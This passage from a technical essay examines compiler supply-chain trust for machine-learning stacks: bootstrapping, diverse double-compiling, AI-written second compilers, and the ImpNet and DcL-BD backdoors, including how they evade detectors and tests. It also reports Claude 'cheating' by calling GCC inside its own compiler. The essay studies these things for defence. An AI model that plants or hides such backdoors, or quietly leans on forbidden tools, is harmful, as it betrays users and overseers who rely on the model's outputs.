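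"Hardware" here includes the firmware and, in Guix, StageX and Nixpkgs, the running kernel, which could in principle alter a file as a compiler reads or writes it. In Guix it also includes the Guile binary. Even when live-bootstrap supplies the kernel, Jansen notes that the computer that prepared the disks, the hardware and firmware, and the source must still be trusted. If the source contains a backdoor, as it did in the case of xz, a full-source bootstrap compiles the backdoor too.

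One reader on LWN doubted that the guarantee is worth much. He argued that the chain starts on closed firmware, which people already have less reason to trust than GCC and Linux binaries, so the project strengthens the part that was already stronger. fosslinux agreed that the firmware is "a gigantic mess" but disputed the comparison, having seen while working on the project how fragile software supply chains are.

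Running the chain on varied hardware would narrow the gap. Another reader suggested using processors from different vendors, firmware of different origins, and machines of different ages. Matching hashes would then be good evidence against a firmware backdoor, because it would have to be present in all these dissimilar machines and have the same effect on each. In 2019 the Reproducible Builds and Bootstrappable Builds projects ran a similar test that varied the software, compiling Mes on three Linux distributions and getting the same binary each time. Since the distributions' compilers differed, this was an early practical use of diverse double-compiling, Wheeler's test with a second compiler.

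### What it costs

Running the chain is less of a problem than preserving its sources. Seventeen hours is tolerable for an occasional job on one build machine, and everybody else can download the result and check its hash. But Jansen had to run the NixOS bootstrap offline, from files collected in advance, because some could no longer be downloaded reliably. A reader on LWN pointed out that the old releases may also be hard to authenticate, since some cryptographic hashes from twenty years ago are no longer secure.

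Maintaining the chain takes more work each year because software keeps acquiring new dependencies. In 2018 glibc began to require Python to build. A Nixpkgs contributor asked in NixOS's chat whether one language's chain would keep growing indefinitely, since each new version of the compiler needed the one before. Some projects have stopped bootstrapping from source. In May 2026 a Nixpkgs developer reported in the same chat that Swift, Apple's programming language, was having to give up its source bootstrap. There was a working way to bootstrap Java 17 from source at the time, but Nixpkgs's Java maintainers declined to take it on because they were already too few for their other work.

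Very few people do the work at the bottom of the chain. Mes 0.26 contained a year of changes by two people. The wider community's chat channel had about 100 people in 2023, up from two six years earlier, and Nieuwenhuizen credits NLnet's early funding with saving a lot of time. But the compilers near the seed have no commercial users who would maintain them if the volunteers left. A small group is also easier for an attacker to join, though anyone can check its output, which nobody could do with 250 MB of binaries.

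Reading the source code takes the most effort. A competent programmer can read the seed in a few hours, but the guarantee assumes that all the source after it is free of backdoors, and someone has to check that. Mes and TinyCC total about 30,000 lines, which one determined reviewer can read. GCC 1.42, a very early release that Guix's developers considered, already had 100,000 lines. The versions of GCC that finish the chain have millions. Many people have read parts of them, which is much better than having no source to read, but nobody has read all of them to check for backdoors. Grove and Vick's plans for StageX include a system for dividing source code review among many people.

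## Checking a compiler with a second compiler

Most people who build a training stack already have a compiler binary, usually from a Linux distributor, and would rather test it than replace it. Diverse double-compiling (DDC) tests the binary by rebuilding the compiler from source by way of a second, unrelated compiler and comparing the result with the original. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, credits the idea to a short 1998 posting by the programmer Henry Spencer. Wheeler's 2005 paper covered only compilers that compile themselves. The dissertation extends the test to other compilers and adds a formal proof.

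### Two compilations and a comparison

Wheeler writes c for a compiler's binary and s for its source code:

- cA is the binary under test, and sA is the source that supposedly produced it.
- cP is the "parent", the compiler that supposedly built cA, and sP is its source.
- cT is the second compiler, which Wheeler calls the "trusted" one.

If compile(s, c) stands for the binary that compiler c produces from source s, the whole test is:

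```
stage1 = compile(sP, cT)
stage2 = compile(sA, stage1)
Is stage2 identical to cA, bit for bit?
```

Developers often release a compiler that has compiled itself. In that case sP and sA are the same, and the tester compiles one source twice.

DDC allows two different compilers to produce different binaries from the same source, as Wheeler explains in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* in response to the common objection that the binaries would never match. The binary stage1 will almost certainly differ from cP, but both come from the same source, so they should behave alike and write the same bytes when they compile sA.

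For example, suppose that the source S of a self-compiling compiler tells it to set a variable to zero with the instruction XOR, while the second compiler, T, uses MOV for the same purpose:

```
Testing a clean binary, A
  T compiles S       -> stage1: made with MOV, writes XOR
  stage1 compiles S  -> stage2: made with XOR, writes XOR
  A itself           ->         made with XOR, writes XOR
  Result: identical

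Testing a corrupted binary, B
  T compiles S       -> stage1: made with MOV, writes XOR
  stage1 compiles S  -> stage2: made with XOR, writes XOR
  B itself           ->         made with XOR, writes XOR, plus a backdoor
  Result: different
```

B would pass the comparison in GCC's three-stage build. DDC detects the backdoor because T never had it to pass on.

### What the proof assumes

Wheeler proved two main results in formal logic. A theorem-proving program found the proofs, and a separate program checked them.

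The more important result is that if stage2 equals cA, then cA does exactly what sA specifies and nothing else. It assumes that:

- cT compiles sP correctly.
- sP, when correctly compiled, is a compiler that compiles sA correctly.
- stage1 and stage2 really come from the two compilations above, and the tester's computer, copying tools and comparison program do not falsify anything.

The second compiler has to be right about only one program. It may be slow, full of bugs, or even backdoored against other software.

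The other result, which requires more assumptions, is that an uncorrupted compiler will pass the check. The parent compiler must be deterministic, giving the same output every time it compiles sA, and its source must not depend on behavior specific to one machine or compiler. The binary cP must match sP, which it will if it was compiled correctly. And cA must have been produced by compiling sA with cP. The second compiler must again compile sP correctly, but it need not be deterministic.

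If the parent compiler's output varies, a clean binary can fail the test, and the tester then has to work out whether the cause is a backdoor, a bug or a timestamp. A backdoored binary can pass only if something in the test itself is corrupt, most plausibly a second compiler with the same backdoor. A different backdoor in the second compiler would normally cause a mismatch.

Because the defender chooses the second compiler last, an attacker would have to put matching backdoors into every compiler the defender might use. The defender can make matching backdoors less likely by picking a compiler from another organisation, or one older than the compiler under test, and running it on another type of processor. A pass gives good grounds for confidence but not certainty, and Wheeler compares it to a legal proof rather than a mathematical one. The defender still has to review the source code, because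 DDC does not detect backdoors there.

### The four demonstrations

Wheeler first tested TinyCC, the small C compiler that Guix later put into its bootstrap chain, with GCC as the second compiler. The binaries initially differed for two innocent reasons. TinyCC mishandled negative 8-bit numbers, so when it compiled itself, it mistranslated its own check for whether a constant fits in one byte and sometimes wrote a six-byte instruction where three bytes would do. It also stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes and left whatever was already in memory in the last two. Wheeler worked around both problems, and the binaries then matched.

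The next two tests used a pair of small Lisp compilers by the researcher Goerigk, one correct and one with a self-copying backdoor aimed at a login program. Both could reproduce themselves from the clean source. With GNU Clisp as the second compiler, stage2 matched the correct binary but not the corrupted one, and a list of the differences immediately showed code that looked for the login program.

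GCC was much harder. Wheeler and a colleague wanted to test the copy that came with Fedora, a Linux distribution, but Fedora had not recorded enough about how it built the compiler for anyone to repeat the build. Wheeler therefore built a fresh copy of GCC and tested that, with Intel's compiler, icc, as the second compiler. He chose the old version 3.0.4 because icc could not easily compile the newer ones he tried. Three more obstacles followed:

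- GCC stored the name of the build directory in its binary, so both builds had to use the same name.
- The build script used a form of the `tail` command that newer systems reject.
- The script reused a support library from the previous stage instead of recompiling it, so the finished GCC mixed the output of two compilers. This contradicted GCC's main description of its build and took a long time to find.

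After Wheeler corrected the build script, the two compilers matched bit for bit. The test showed that DDC works on a compiler of GCC's size, but it did not verify a copy that anyone was using. It also did not cover the assembler, the linker, the C library or the operating system, any of which could hide a backdoor.

The only backdoor in these tests was in a toy compiler. Wheeler cites later work by Yrjan Skrimstad (2018), who planted a backdoor in the Go compiler and detected it with DDC. Much of the trouble with GCC came from details such as directory names and missing build records, which reproducible-build projects have since learned to control.

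### Testing a binary or replacing it

Diverse double-compiling (DDC) helps the owner of a suspect compiler binary decide whether to keep it, while a full-source bootstrap discards the binary. DDC needs only a few compilations and one suitable second compiler, rather than the chain of compilers that a bootstrap requires. However, someone has to judge whether the second compiler is independent enough, which isn't necessary with a bootstrap.

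A Linux distributor could use a GCC built from a readable seed, as in StageX or Nixpkgs, as the second compiler to test the GCC it already ships. A match would give users of the shipped binary most of the assurance of a bootstrap without making them run one. The distributor could instead ship the bootstrapped compiler, but Wheeler warns that relying entirely on the second compiler only moves the attacker's target. If the distributor compares the two, the attacker has to corrupt both. Few people would need to run the test themselves, because a trusted organisation could publish the hashes of binaries that pass.

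DDC can also check the programs near the seed. Wheeler believes the 2019 test of GNU Mes was the first publicly acknowledged use of DDC outside his own work. He thinks the test added only limited confidence, because the three distributions all used versions of GCC and shared many other components. The developers later got the same result with TinyCC.

### Second compilers for a training stack

DDC requires a second compiler for the language a tool is written in. XLA's core is written in C++, so checking it requires a second C++ compiler. A second tensor compiler is unnecessary, and its kernels would differ from XLA's anyway.

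| Tool to check | Available second compiler | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| GCC | Clang | GCC probably compiled early versions of Clang |
| Clang | GCC, or Microsoft's C++ compiler | The same shared history, in the case of GCC |
| rustc | mrustc, for versions up to 1.90 | Later versions need a chain of rebuilds from there |
| Triton, XLA, TVM, PyTorch's core | Any that can check the C++ compiler that built them | Others must be able to repeat the published build exactly |
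| nvcc, ptxas, cuBLAS | Of no use to outsiders | NVIDIA does not publish the source |

The general form of DDC suits tools like Triton. If GCC built the published Triton binary, GCC is the parent. Clang compiles GCC's source, the resulting GCC compiles Triton's source, and the tester compares the new Triton binary with the published one. A match would rule out hidden additions both by GCC and by whoever packaged Triton.

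The C++ compilers matter most, and few of them are independent. Intel has replaced icc with a compiler based on LLVM, so Intel's current compiler can't serve as an independent check on Clang. Clang can also compile GPU code written in C++ and so partially replace nvcc, but compiling with Clang does not show what is in the nvcc binary.

### Whether AI makes second compilers cheap

Wheeler suggested that defenders without a suitable second compiler could write one, and even keep it secret. Writing a compiler used to be a lot of work. Regehr (2026) quotes the computer scientist George Necula, who expected to spend two weeks on a C parser and was still fixing bugs a year later.

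In February 2026 the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler in Rust. His *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the work took two weeks and just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines and can build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor. The programs it produces are slower than those GCC produces with all its optimisation turned off. Jones found in *An LLM generated C compiler* that it handles correct C well but is very poor at noticing errors. Neither weakness matters much for DDC, because the second compiler only has to translate one correct program.

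Mistranslations are a bigger problem. In early tests with randomly generated programs, the compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one generator and 5 of 101 from another. Regehr, whose research group wrote both generators, then had OpenAI's Codex fix 11 bugs. After that, about 200,000 programs from each generator revealed no more. Many of the 11 bugs involved the signs of integers, as did the bug that spoiled Wheeler's first comparison with TinyCC. Any remaining bugs would probably waste a tester's time with false alarms, but they are very unlikely to make a backdoored binary pass.

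The compiler handles only C, though, and Clang and all recent versions of GCC are written in C++. It could help check them only indirectly, by compiling a version of GCC older than 4.8, which would then be used to build newer compilers in sequence. Carlini does not report trying the compiler on GCC.

A C++ compiler would be a much larger job, but models have improved since February. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work of moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. Sumner reports that the rewrite took 11 days. *Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites* (2026) reports six, counts about a million lines of Rust, and states that the new version passed 99.8% of Bun's existing tests. Those tests were in TypeScript, so they worked equally well on the old and new versions, which Sumner considers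 essential to the rewrite (quoted in Willison, 2026). The public test suites for GCC and Clang could serve the same purpose for a new C++ compiler. The Bun rewrite is not conclusive evidence, because translating a finished program is easier than writing a compiler from a language standard, but any large AI developer could probably now produce a second C++ compiler.

Low cost also improves security, because a defender can have a new compiler written after receiving the suspect binary. Whoever planted a backdoor in that binary could hardly have prepared for a compiler that did not exist yet.

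### The model as a trusted tool

A tester who uses an AI-written compiler has to consider how the model wrote it. Carlini calls Claude's compiler a clean-room implementation because Claude had no internet access. *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* disputes the term because the model had almost certainly seen the source of GCC and Clang in training. This is a minor concern for DDC, since a model could learn GCC's mistakes from its source, but not a backdoor of Thompson's kind, which exists only in binaries.

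The agents' use of GCC is more troubling. Claude could not make the code for one early step of booting Linux on x86 small enough, so it "simply cheats," in Carlini's words, and calls GCC. The demonstration also used GCC's assembler and linker. If a second compiler called GCC during a test of GCC, it could bring in the backdoor the tester was looking for. The tester should therefore run the second compiler on a machine without the suspect one. Agents told to achieve a match should also have no access to the suspect binary, which they might copy from, or to the final comparison.

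Hardly anyone will read 100,000 lines of generated code. After fixing the compiler, Regehr wrote, "I don’t care to try to understand a vibe coded C compiler." An unread compiler can still serve as the second compiler in DDC, because even a malicious one would produce a false pass only if it added the same backdoor as the suspect binary. It would be much more dangerous in a bootstrap chain, where any backdoor it inserted could end up in the finished software with no second result to compare.

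Some AI tools already depend on code that a model wrote. Willison (2026) found evidence in his own installation that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, now runs on the Rust version of Bun. Claude largely wrote that version, so people who program with Claude Code rely on Claude's earlier work, much as a new version of a self-hosting compiler relies on the previous version to build it. Reviewers can look for a backdoor in Bun's source code, but there are about a million lines to check. These include 13,365 blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer rather than the Rust compiler must ensure that memory is used correctly.

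## ImpNet, a backdoor added by a modified machine-learning compiler

A tampered machine-learning compiler can change a model's answers, much as Thompson's compiler added a secret password to a login program. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) gave the first detailed demonstration. The researchers modified the TVM compiler so that it added a backdoor to the models it compiled, while the training data, weights and architecture stayed clean.

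### What the modified compiler added

TVM represents a trained model as a graph of mathematical operations and translates the graph in stages into machine code. The modified version added some operations to the graph, which check each input for the trigger and replace the model's output if they find it:

```
clean TVM      any input             -> the model's own output
modified TVM   input without trigger -> the model's own output
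               input with trigger    -> an output the attacker chose
```

In one demonstration, an image classifier labelled a photograph of a cat as a lion when the photograph contained the trigger, which was invisible to people. In another, a filter for harmful text passed text it would otherwise have flagged. The backdoor worked on 100% of inputs with the trigger, did not reduce accuracy on clean inputs and had a negligible effect on speed.

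These scores are less remarkable than they look. Many model backdoors depend on training the model to respond to a trigger, which it may learn to do imperfectly. ImpNet's backdoor is ordinary program logic, which either detects the trigger or does not. The paper's comparison also lists two earlier attacks with 100% success and no average loss of accuracy, although on other models and data. ImpNet was new in using the compiler to insert the backdoor.

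The researchers looked for the backdoor in a compiled copy of BERT, a language model, using Ghidra, a US National Security Agency tool that turns machine code back into approximate source code. The program's top-level structure had not changed. One function of about 12,000 lines had gained about 600 more, and the whole model came to tens of thousands of lines. The researchers knew what they had added, but they think it is intractable in general to find such a backdoor without knowing the attack in advance. A defender with a clean copy of TVM could at least compile the same model and look for differences, which is one use for a compiler of known origin.

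### Why the usual checks missed it

Most defences against model backdoors assume that the attacker tampered with the training or the weights. ImpNet's modified compiler changes neither, so filters that search the training data for poisoned examples and tools that inspect or repair the weights find nothing.

Tests of the compiled model run the backdoored code, but they reveal the backdoor only if a test input contains the trigger. The researchers searched Wikipedia for their text trigger and found no match. They call ImpNet "blackbox-undetectable", meaning that nobody can find the backdoor by trying inputs. This claim is convincing for their image trigger but less so for their text trigger. They estimate that a defender who knew the scheme would have only about five million possibilities to try, and they claim only that this would fend off a casual defender.

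Tests designed for compilers also miss the backdoor. In metamorphic testing, a tester changes a model in ways that should not affect its answers, compiles both versions and compares their answers. A modified compiler puts the same backdoor into both, so the answers still agree. A cryptographic signature shows who published a compiled model but not whether the publisher's compiler added a backdoor.

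The researchers also considered running every input twice, once with a little random noise added. The noise should destroy a trigger, so very different answers would suggest a backdoor. This doubles the computation, and they do not consider it reliable. They conclude that users need provenance, which is evidence of where each part of a system came from and what produced it. Their Light Blue Touchpaper blog post, *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, extends this to the model, the tools that compile it, the training data and even the order of the data, "in short, everything". Bootstrappable builds can supply this evidence for open-source compilers.

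### What has followed

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, places ImpNet in a line of work that starts with Thompson's lecture. It groups ImpNet with other attacks that hide logic in a model's graph, such as ShadowLogic from the security company HiddenLayer. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a later attack, DcL-BD, in which an official, unmodified compiler activates a backdoor hidden in the model.

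Evidence of such backdoors in real use is weak. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, examined 4.47 million model versions on the sharing site Hugging Face and raised about 352,000 warnings of all kinds, some of them for graphs that appeared to contain a hidden branch. The survey's introduction calls this "real-world evidence", but a later passage says that no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger these branches, and calls them suspicious rather than confirmed. The later wording is sounder, because a scanner that recognises patterns in a graph can't distinguish a malicious branch from one that is merely odd. There is also no indication that a tampered compiler produced the flagged files.

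### A precompiled model

Clifford and colleagues describe three ways for an attacker to get the backdoor to a user: publish a model that is already compiled, distribute a tampered compiler binary, or contribute malicious source code to an honest compiler. Bootstrapping was designed to counter tampered binaries and is much less useful in the other two cases.

Someone who downloads a precompiled model never runs a compiler, so a bootstrapped compiler on their machine doesn't protect them. Precompiled models are very common, because applications that include a model usually ship at least part of it in compiled form. An attacker who publishes the model could backdoor it in other ways, as the paper acknowledges, but ImpNet would be harder to detect.

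A bootstrapped compiler helps if users can get the weights and compile the model themselves. This is often impractical for phone applications because the weights may not be public and compilation is demanding. The publisher could instead use a bootstrapped compiler and make the build reproducible, so that an outsider with access to the weights could repeat it and compare the results. The ImpNet researchers urge people who use models for safety-critical purposes to reject precompiled ones.

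PyTorch users are in a similar position with cuBLAS's precompiled kernels, since they have just as little ability to check what the compiler did. ImpNet does not apply directly to these kernels because they are general mathematical routines rather than a particular model.

### A tampered compiler binary

A user may install TVM as a prebuilt package without checking that it matches the public source. If the package contains the modified version, every model the user compiles has the backdoor. The user can avoid this by building TVM from reviewed source with a bootstrapped C++ compiler.

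Most of the protection comes from rebuilding TVM, since TVM does not compile later versions of itself. The C++ compiler needs to be bootstrapped because it could otherwise insert a backdoor into TVM during the rebuild. A user who prefers to keep the published package can test it by diverse double-compiling if the published build is repeatable.

A user could have found the change the researchers made to TVM without rebuilding it, by comparing the installed files with the public repository. This change was in TVM's Python code, which Python packages normally include as readable text. The same check would cover most of TorchInductor, which is also largely Python. For the C++ parts of either compiler, a rebuild is the only practical test.

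The paper's tampered-binary scenario also includes companies that compile models for their customers. Customers can't rebuild a compiler that runs only on the company's servers, and nobody outside the vendor can rebuild a closed-source one. The researchers therefore advise against proprietary compilers that users cannot verify, at least where safety is critical. This advice would be hard to follow in a training stack, because NVIDIA's ptxas is such a compiler.

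### A malicious contribution to the source

An attacker can also write a useful addition to an existing compiler, such as support for a new type of chip, and hide the backdoor code in it. If the compiler's maintainers accept the addition, the malicious code becomes part of the official source. Bootstrapping, reproducible builds and diverse double-compiling do not detect it, because the binary does what the source specifies.

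To support this scenario, the paper cites the malicious package that reached users of PyTorch's nightly builds in December 2022. The comparison is loose because the attacker hijacked a dependency rather than getting code past PyTorch's reviewers. The xz backdoor is a closer precedent because the attacker in that case first became a trusted maintainer.

Source review is the direct defence, but automated tools help little. Typical analysers detect mistakes such as writing outside a block of memory, but ImpNet's unwanted behaviour is written in valid code. The researchers think that only a person reading line by line would notice it, and that few projects still review code so closely. They also warn that outsiders can write extensions to MLIR, the framework beneath Triton, without adding them to the main project, so a user may adopt one that the project's reviewers never saw.

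The only figure for reviewers' performance comes from a user study that Childress and colleagues cite, in which just 37% of professional reviewers noticed an extra branch inserted into a model's architecture. The rate could be higher for compiler source, because optimiser code that makes a model's output depend on a particular input pattern is hard to justify. It could also be lower, because compilers are much larger than model definitions. Clifford and colleagues urge compiler teams to watch their source closely, even if doing so prevents them from supporting every type of hardware.

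### Checking each translation

Translation validation removes the need to trust the compiler's source. A separate program, the validator, takes the code before and after compilation and tries to prove that both versions compute the same thing. Researchers built such validators for conventional optimising compilers about twenty years ago. A validator that could handle a whole model would reject ImpNet's output, no matter who wrote the malicious code, because the compiled model gives a different answer from the original whenever the trigger is present.

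But even machine-learning compilers without a backdoor change a model's results slightly. They reorder arithmetic to make it faster, and because computers round numbers at each step, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Chen and colleagues found small differences with all three compilers they tested. A validator would therefore have to prove that the results match within a tolerance, rather than exactly. ImpNet's changes would exceed any sensible tolerance, since it replaces the whole answer, but it is difficult to prove such a bound for every possible input to a large network. Checking one optimisation at a time is probably more realistic than comparing the original graph with the finished machine code, but it would miss a modification made between two checked steps.

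### Verified compilers

A verified compiler comes with a proof that it preserves the meaning of every program it compiles. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler begun in the 2000s. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), it was one of the first major successes of large-scale software verification and showed that such proofs were possible for a realistic optimising compiler. The proofs took a lot of work; Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts them at eight times as many lines as the compiler itself.

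Anyone who adds an optimisation to a verified compiler, including a malicious contributor, must also supply a proof that it preserves meaning, and no valid proof exists for an optimisation that inserts a backdoor. Reviewers could then concentrate on the definition of "meaning" and worry much less about each new piece of code.

Compiler verification prevents this attack only if the machine-learning compiler itself is verified. CompCert would not stop the attack on TVM because it compiles C, and TVM's core is written in C++. Even a verified C++ compiler would faithfully translate the malicious source, just as a bootstrapped one does.

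A verified compiler is also a program that someone has to compile. CompCert's developers generate most of it as OCaml code, which an ordinary OCaml compiler then compiles, so a backdoor in that OCaml compiler could undo what the proof guarantees. CakeML, a verified compiler for a language related to OCaml, avoids this problem. Its developers ran the compiler on its own source inside a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking proofs, which gave them a theorem about the resulting machine code. They still have to trust the proof assistant. Clifford and colleagues raise the same worry about CompCert, whose proofs also depended on software. A bootstrappable build of the proof checker would address part of that worry.

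Compilers are quickly becoming easier to verify. *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research*, from the investment firm Paradigm, describes Solidus, a verified compiler for Ethereum blockchain programs. AI models wrote the compiler and proved it correct. According to Paradigm, "No human read or wrote a single line of code," although people still had to guide the work. Solidus doesn't yet accept Solidity, the language that most Ethereum programmers use, partly because nobody had formally defined what Solidity programs mean. A verified machine-learning compiler would also need a formal definition of what a PyTorch model means, including how much rounding error is acceptable.

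### Proofs about the binary itself

Researchers can also prove properties of a finished binary, whatever compiler produced it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October, reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work, a collaboration with the company Theorem, took a few weeks and started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of unusual inputs to make it crash. For 239 of these tests, Claude proved that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A proof checker called Rocq confirmed the proofs, so nobody had to read their roughly 180 million lines, a figure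 reported in OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

These proofs do not depend on an honest compiler. If a backdoored GCC had added code that could crash one of the programs, the proof for that program would have failed. But a backdoor like ImpNet returns a wrong answer and exits normally, so a no-crash proof would still succeed. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) makes the general point that a checked proof covers only the model and specification it was written for.

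Exposing ImpNet would take a proof about the program's answers. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) proved something similar for xv6, a small operating system used in teaching. They showed, for instance, that when a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. The theorem is about the bytes of the compiled kernel and programs, so the researchers did not have to trust the ordinary GCC they compiled them with. A compiler backdoor that changed the printed text would make the theorem false.

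An equivalent theorem for a compiled model would state that its answer to every input is the one that its weights and architecture specify, within a tolerance for rounding. A proof of that would exclude ImpNet in all three scenarios, even for a precompiled model, as long as the user also had the weights. Neither project attempted anything like this for a neural network, and several things make it hard:

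- The stronger theorem costs more. OpenNET's figures work out at about 33 lines of proof per machine instruction, and those for xv6 at about 180. The xv6 proof also has to deal with several processor cores running at once.
- The proofs cover simplified conditions. Anthropic's apply to single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors, linked in a way that few people use. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's admission that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM". Leip's team has since proved a property of a complete x86 program, but it too is single-threaded, and the proof assumes one specific processor.
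- A proof about machine code needs an exact description of what each instruction does. RISC-V has a public one. NVIDIA's SASS is largely undocumented, so outsiders would probably have to stop at PTX and trust ptxas for the last step.

The proof checker and the description of the hardware must also be correct. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have moved their proof from the Rocq checker to Lean, which gives them a safeguard similar to Wheeler's second compiler.

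For now, teams that maintain machine-learning compilers must rely mainly on people reading contributions. Proving individual optimisations correct is the most plausible next step, because it would limit what reviewers have to judge without requiring a proof about a whole model.

### Deployment and training

Unlike Thompson's backdoor, ImpNet does not copy itself, and it affects a model only when someone compiles it for use. The weights remain clean, so the owner can remove the backdoor by recompiling the model from the same weights with a clean compiler. If a compiler corrupted the training run, the damage would be in the weights, so it would reach everyone who used them, and recompiling would not remove it.

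Neither ImpNet nor the later attacks described here show a compiler corrupting a training run. Clifford and colleagues mention that compilation for training "also has attack vectors", but they omit it from their diagram of where an attacker could insert a backdoor, and they do not test it. The closest result they cite is by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, who showed that malicious code in the loss function, which measures the model's errors during training, can plant a backdoor even when the attacker has never seen the training data.

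That result makes an attack on training plausible, because `torch.compile` can generate the code that computes the loss and the weight updates. It does not show how difficult such an attack would be from inside a compiler. ImpNet only has to replace an output when a trigger appears, whereas an attack on training would have to leave a particular behaviour in the weights after many thousands of updates, without disturbing the metrics that developers watch during the run.

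## DcL-BD, a backdoor activated by an unmodified compiler

An unmodified compiler can also activate a backdoor if an attacker has prepared the model for it. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this in September 2025 with the DcL-BD attack. The trigger has no effect on their model until the user compiles it with an official copy of a compiler such as TVM, after which the trigger controls the model's answer. The work received a Distinguished Paper Award at a leading security conference, according to Columbia Computer Science's *Security Research Recognized at IEEE S&P 2026*.

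### Why compilation changes the numbers

Honest compilers slightly change a model's results because a rounded sum can depend on the order of the additions. The usual 32-bit format keeps about seven significant decimal digits, but the effect is easier to see with three:

```
(100 + 0.4) + 0.4   ->   100 + 0.4   ->   100
100 + (0.4 + 0.4)   ->   100 + 0.8   ->   101
```

The exact answer is 100.8. In the first line, each 0.4 is too small to change the 100, so both disappear.

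The order of the additions depends partly on how the hardware divides the work. One processor core adds a long list from start to finish, whereas two cores can each add half of it and then combine their totals. Different GPUs also divide the work differently. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) added up the squares of 10,000 copies of 0.01 on two NVIDIA cards, which should give exactly 1. The A100 gave 0.99999994 and the H100 gave 0.99999905.

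Compilers also merge neighbouring operations, which they call operator fusion. Chen and colleagues gave TVM a model with just two operators and looked at what came out:

```
original   ((0.1 × x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0
compiled   0.1 × x + 0.2
```

These functions are mathematically the same. TVM computes the constants in advance, so the compiled model performs fewer operations for each input. But binary floating-point arithmetic cannot represent 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 exactly, and the original model rounds after steps that the compiled version skips, so their results can differ in the last digits.

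### Three grades of equivalence

Chen and colleagues define three ways in which a classifier and its compiled form can be equivalent:

| Grade | What must match | For which inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic equivalence | The score of every class | All possible inputs |
| Decision equivalence | The class with the highest score | All possible inputs |
| Observable decision equivalence | The class with the highest score | A finite sample of inputs |

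The researchers compiled three image classifiers with `torch.compile`, TVM and ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's program for running models, on a CPU and a GPU. They compared each compiled model with its original on 100 test images. The scores never matched exactly, but they differed by less than a millionth, and the chosen class was always the same. The compilers therefore achieved observable decision equivalence but not semantic equivalence. Testing cannot establish full decision equivalence because there are too many possible inputs.

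A hundred matching answers are weak evidence that two versions agree, even on ordinary inputs. If they disagreed on 1% of inputs, 100 random tests would miss this about 37% of the time, according to a calculation in *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-written by Simin Chen.

### What the attack achieved

The attacker publishes a model on a site such as Hugging Face and needs no access to the victim's computer. The victim downloads the model, checks its accuracy, scans it for backdoors and then compiles it to make it run faster. In the main experiments, the attacker knows which compiler the victim will use. This is a fair assumption, since only a few compilers are popular and anyone can download them.

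Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers with the same three compilers and two hardware platforms, which makes 36 combinations. The table shows how often an image with the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer:

| Classes the model distinguishes | Pure chance | Before compilation | After compilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9.7–10.8% | 100% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.0–1.5% | 99.9–100% |
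| 200 | 0.5% | 0.6–1.9% | 96.6–100% |

On images without the trigger, the prepared models chose the same class before and after compilation at least 99.9% of the time, a rate similar to that of clean models. The prepared models were up to three percentage points less accurate than clean ones, but a user would need a clean copy to notice. In smaller tests, the attack also succeeded every time with NVIDIA's TensorRT and with a compiler based on MLIR, and it succeeded 99% of the time on the language models BERT and RoBERTa.

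Four backdoor detectors (Neural Cleanse, SCAn, MM-BD and STRIP) gave the prepared models scores similar to those of clean models, while a conventional backdoor stood out. The detectors examined the models before compilation, when the trigger had no effect, which helps explain the result. Scanning the compiled model is harder because some detectors need gradients, which show how each input value affects the output, and compilation usually removes the ability to compute them. STRIP needs only inputs and outputs, so a defender could at least try it on the compiled model.

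Testing with a different compiler may also miss the backdoor. Chen and colleagues prepared one model for `torch.compile` on a GPU. The trigger worked 99.8% of the time in that setting, but only at chance level in the other five, including `torch.compile` on a CPU. A defender therefore has to test the compiled program that will be deployed, on the same kind of hardware.

### Flips that nobody planted

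Chen and colleagues also tested models that nobody had tampered with. They compiled 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face with `torch.compile`, including a Microsoft image classifier with more than 220 million downloads. They altered ordinary photographs to find images on which a model's two highest scores were almost tied, so that a tiny difference could decide between them. For 31 of the models, they found images that the compiled model classified differently from the original. They then replaced as many pixels as they could with random values, as long as compilation still changed the class at least 80% of the time, and called the remaining pixels a "natural trigger".

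"Backdoor" is a poor description of these cases, which are closer to adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model go wrong). Nobody planted the behaviour or chose the resulting answer, since the model switches between two classes that it already rated almost equally. In one example, the researchers could randomise 25,373 pixels, about half of a standard 224-by-224 image, so the "trigger" was roughly the other half. An attacker could hardly add a pattern that large to somebody else's photograph unnoticed. Nearly all the images that contain such a trigger are half noise, which weakens the paper's argument that the trigger is dangerous because an astronomical number of images contain it.

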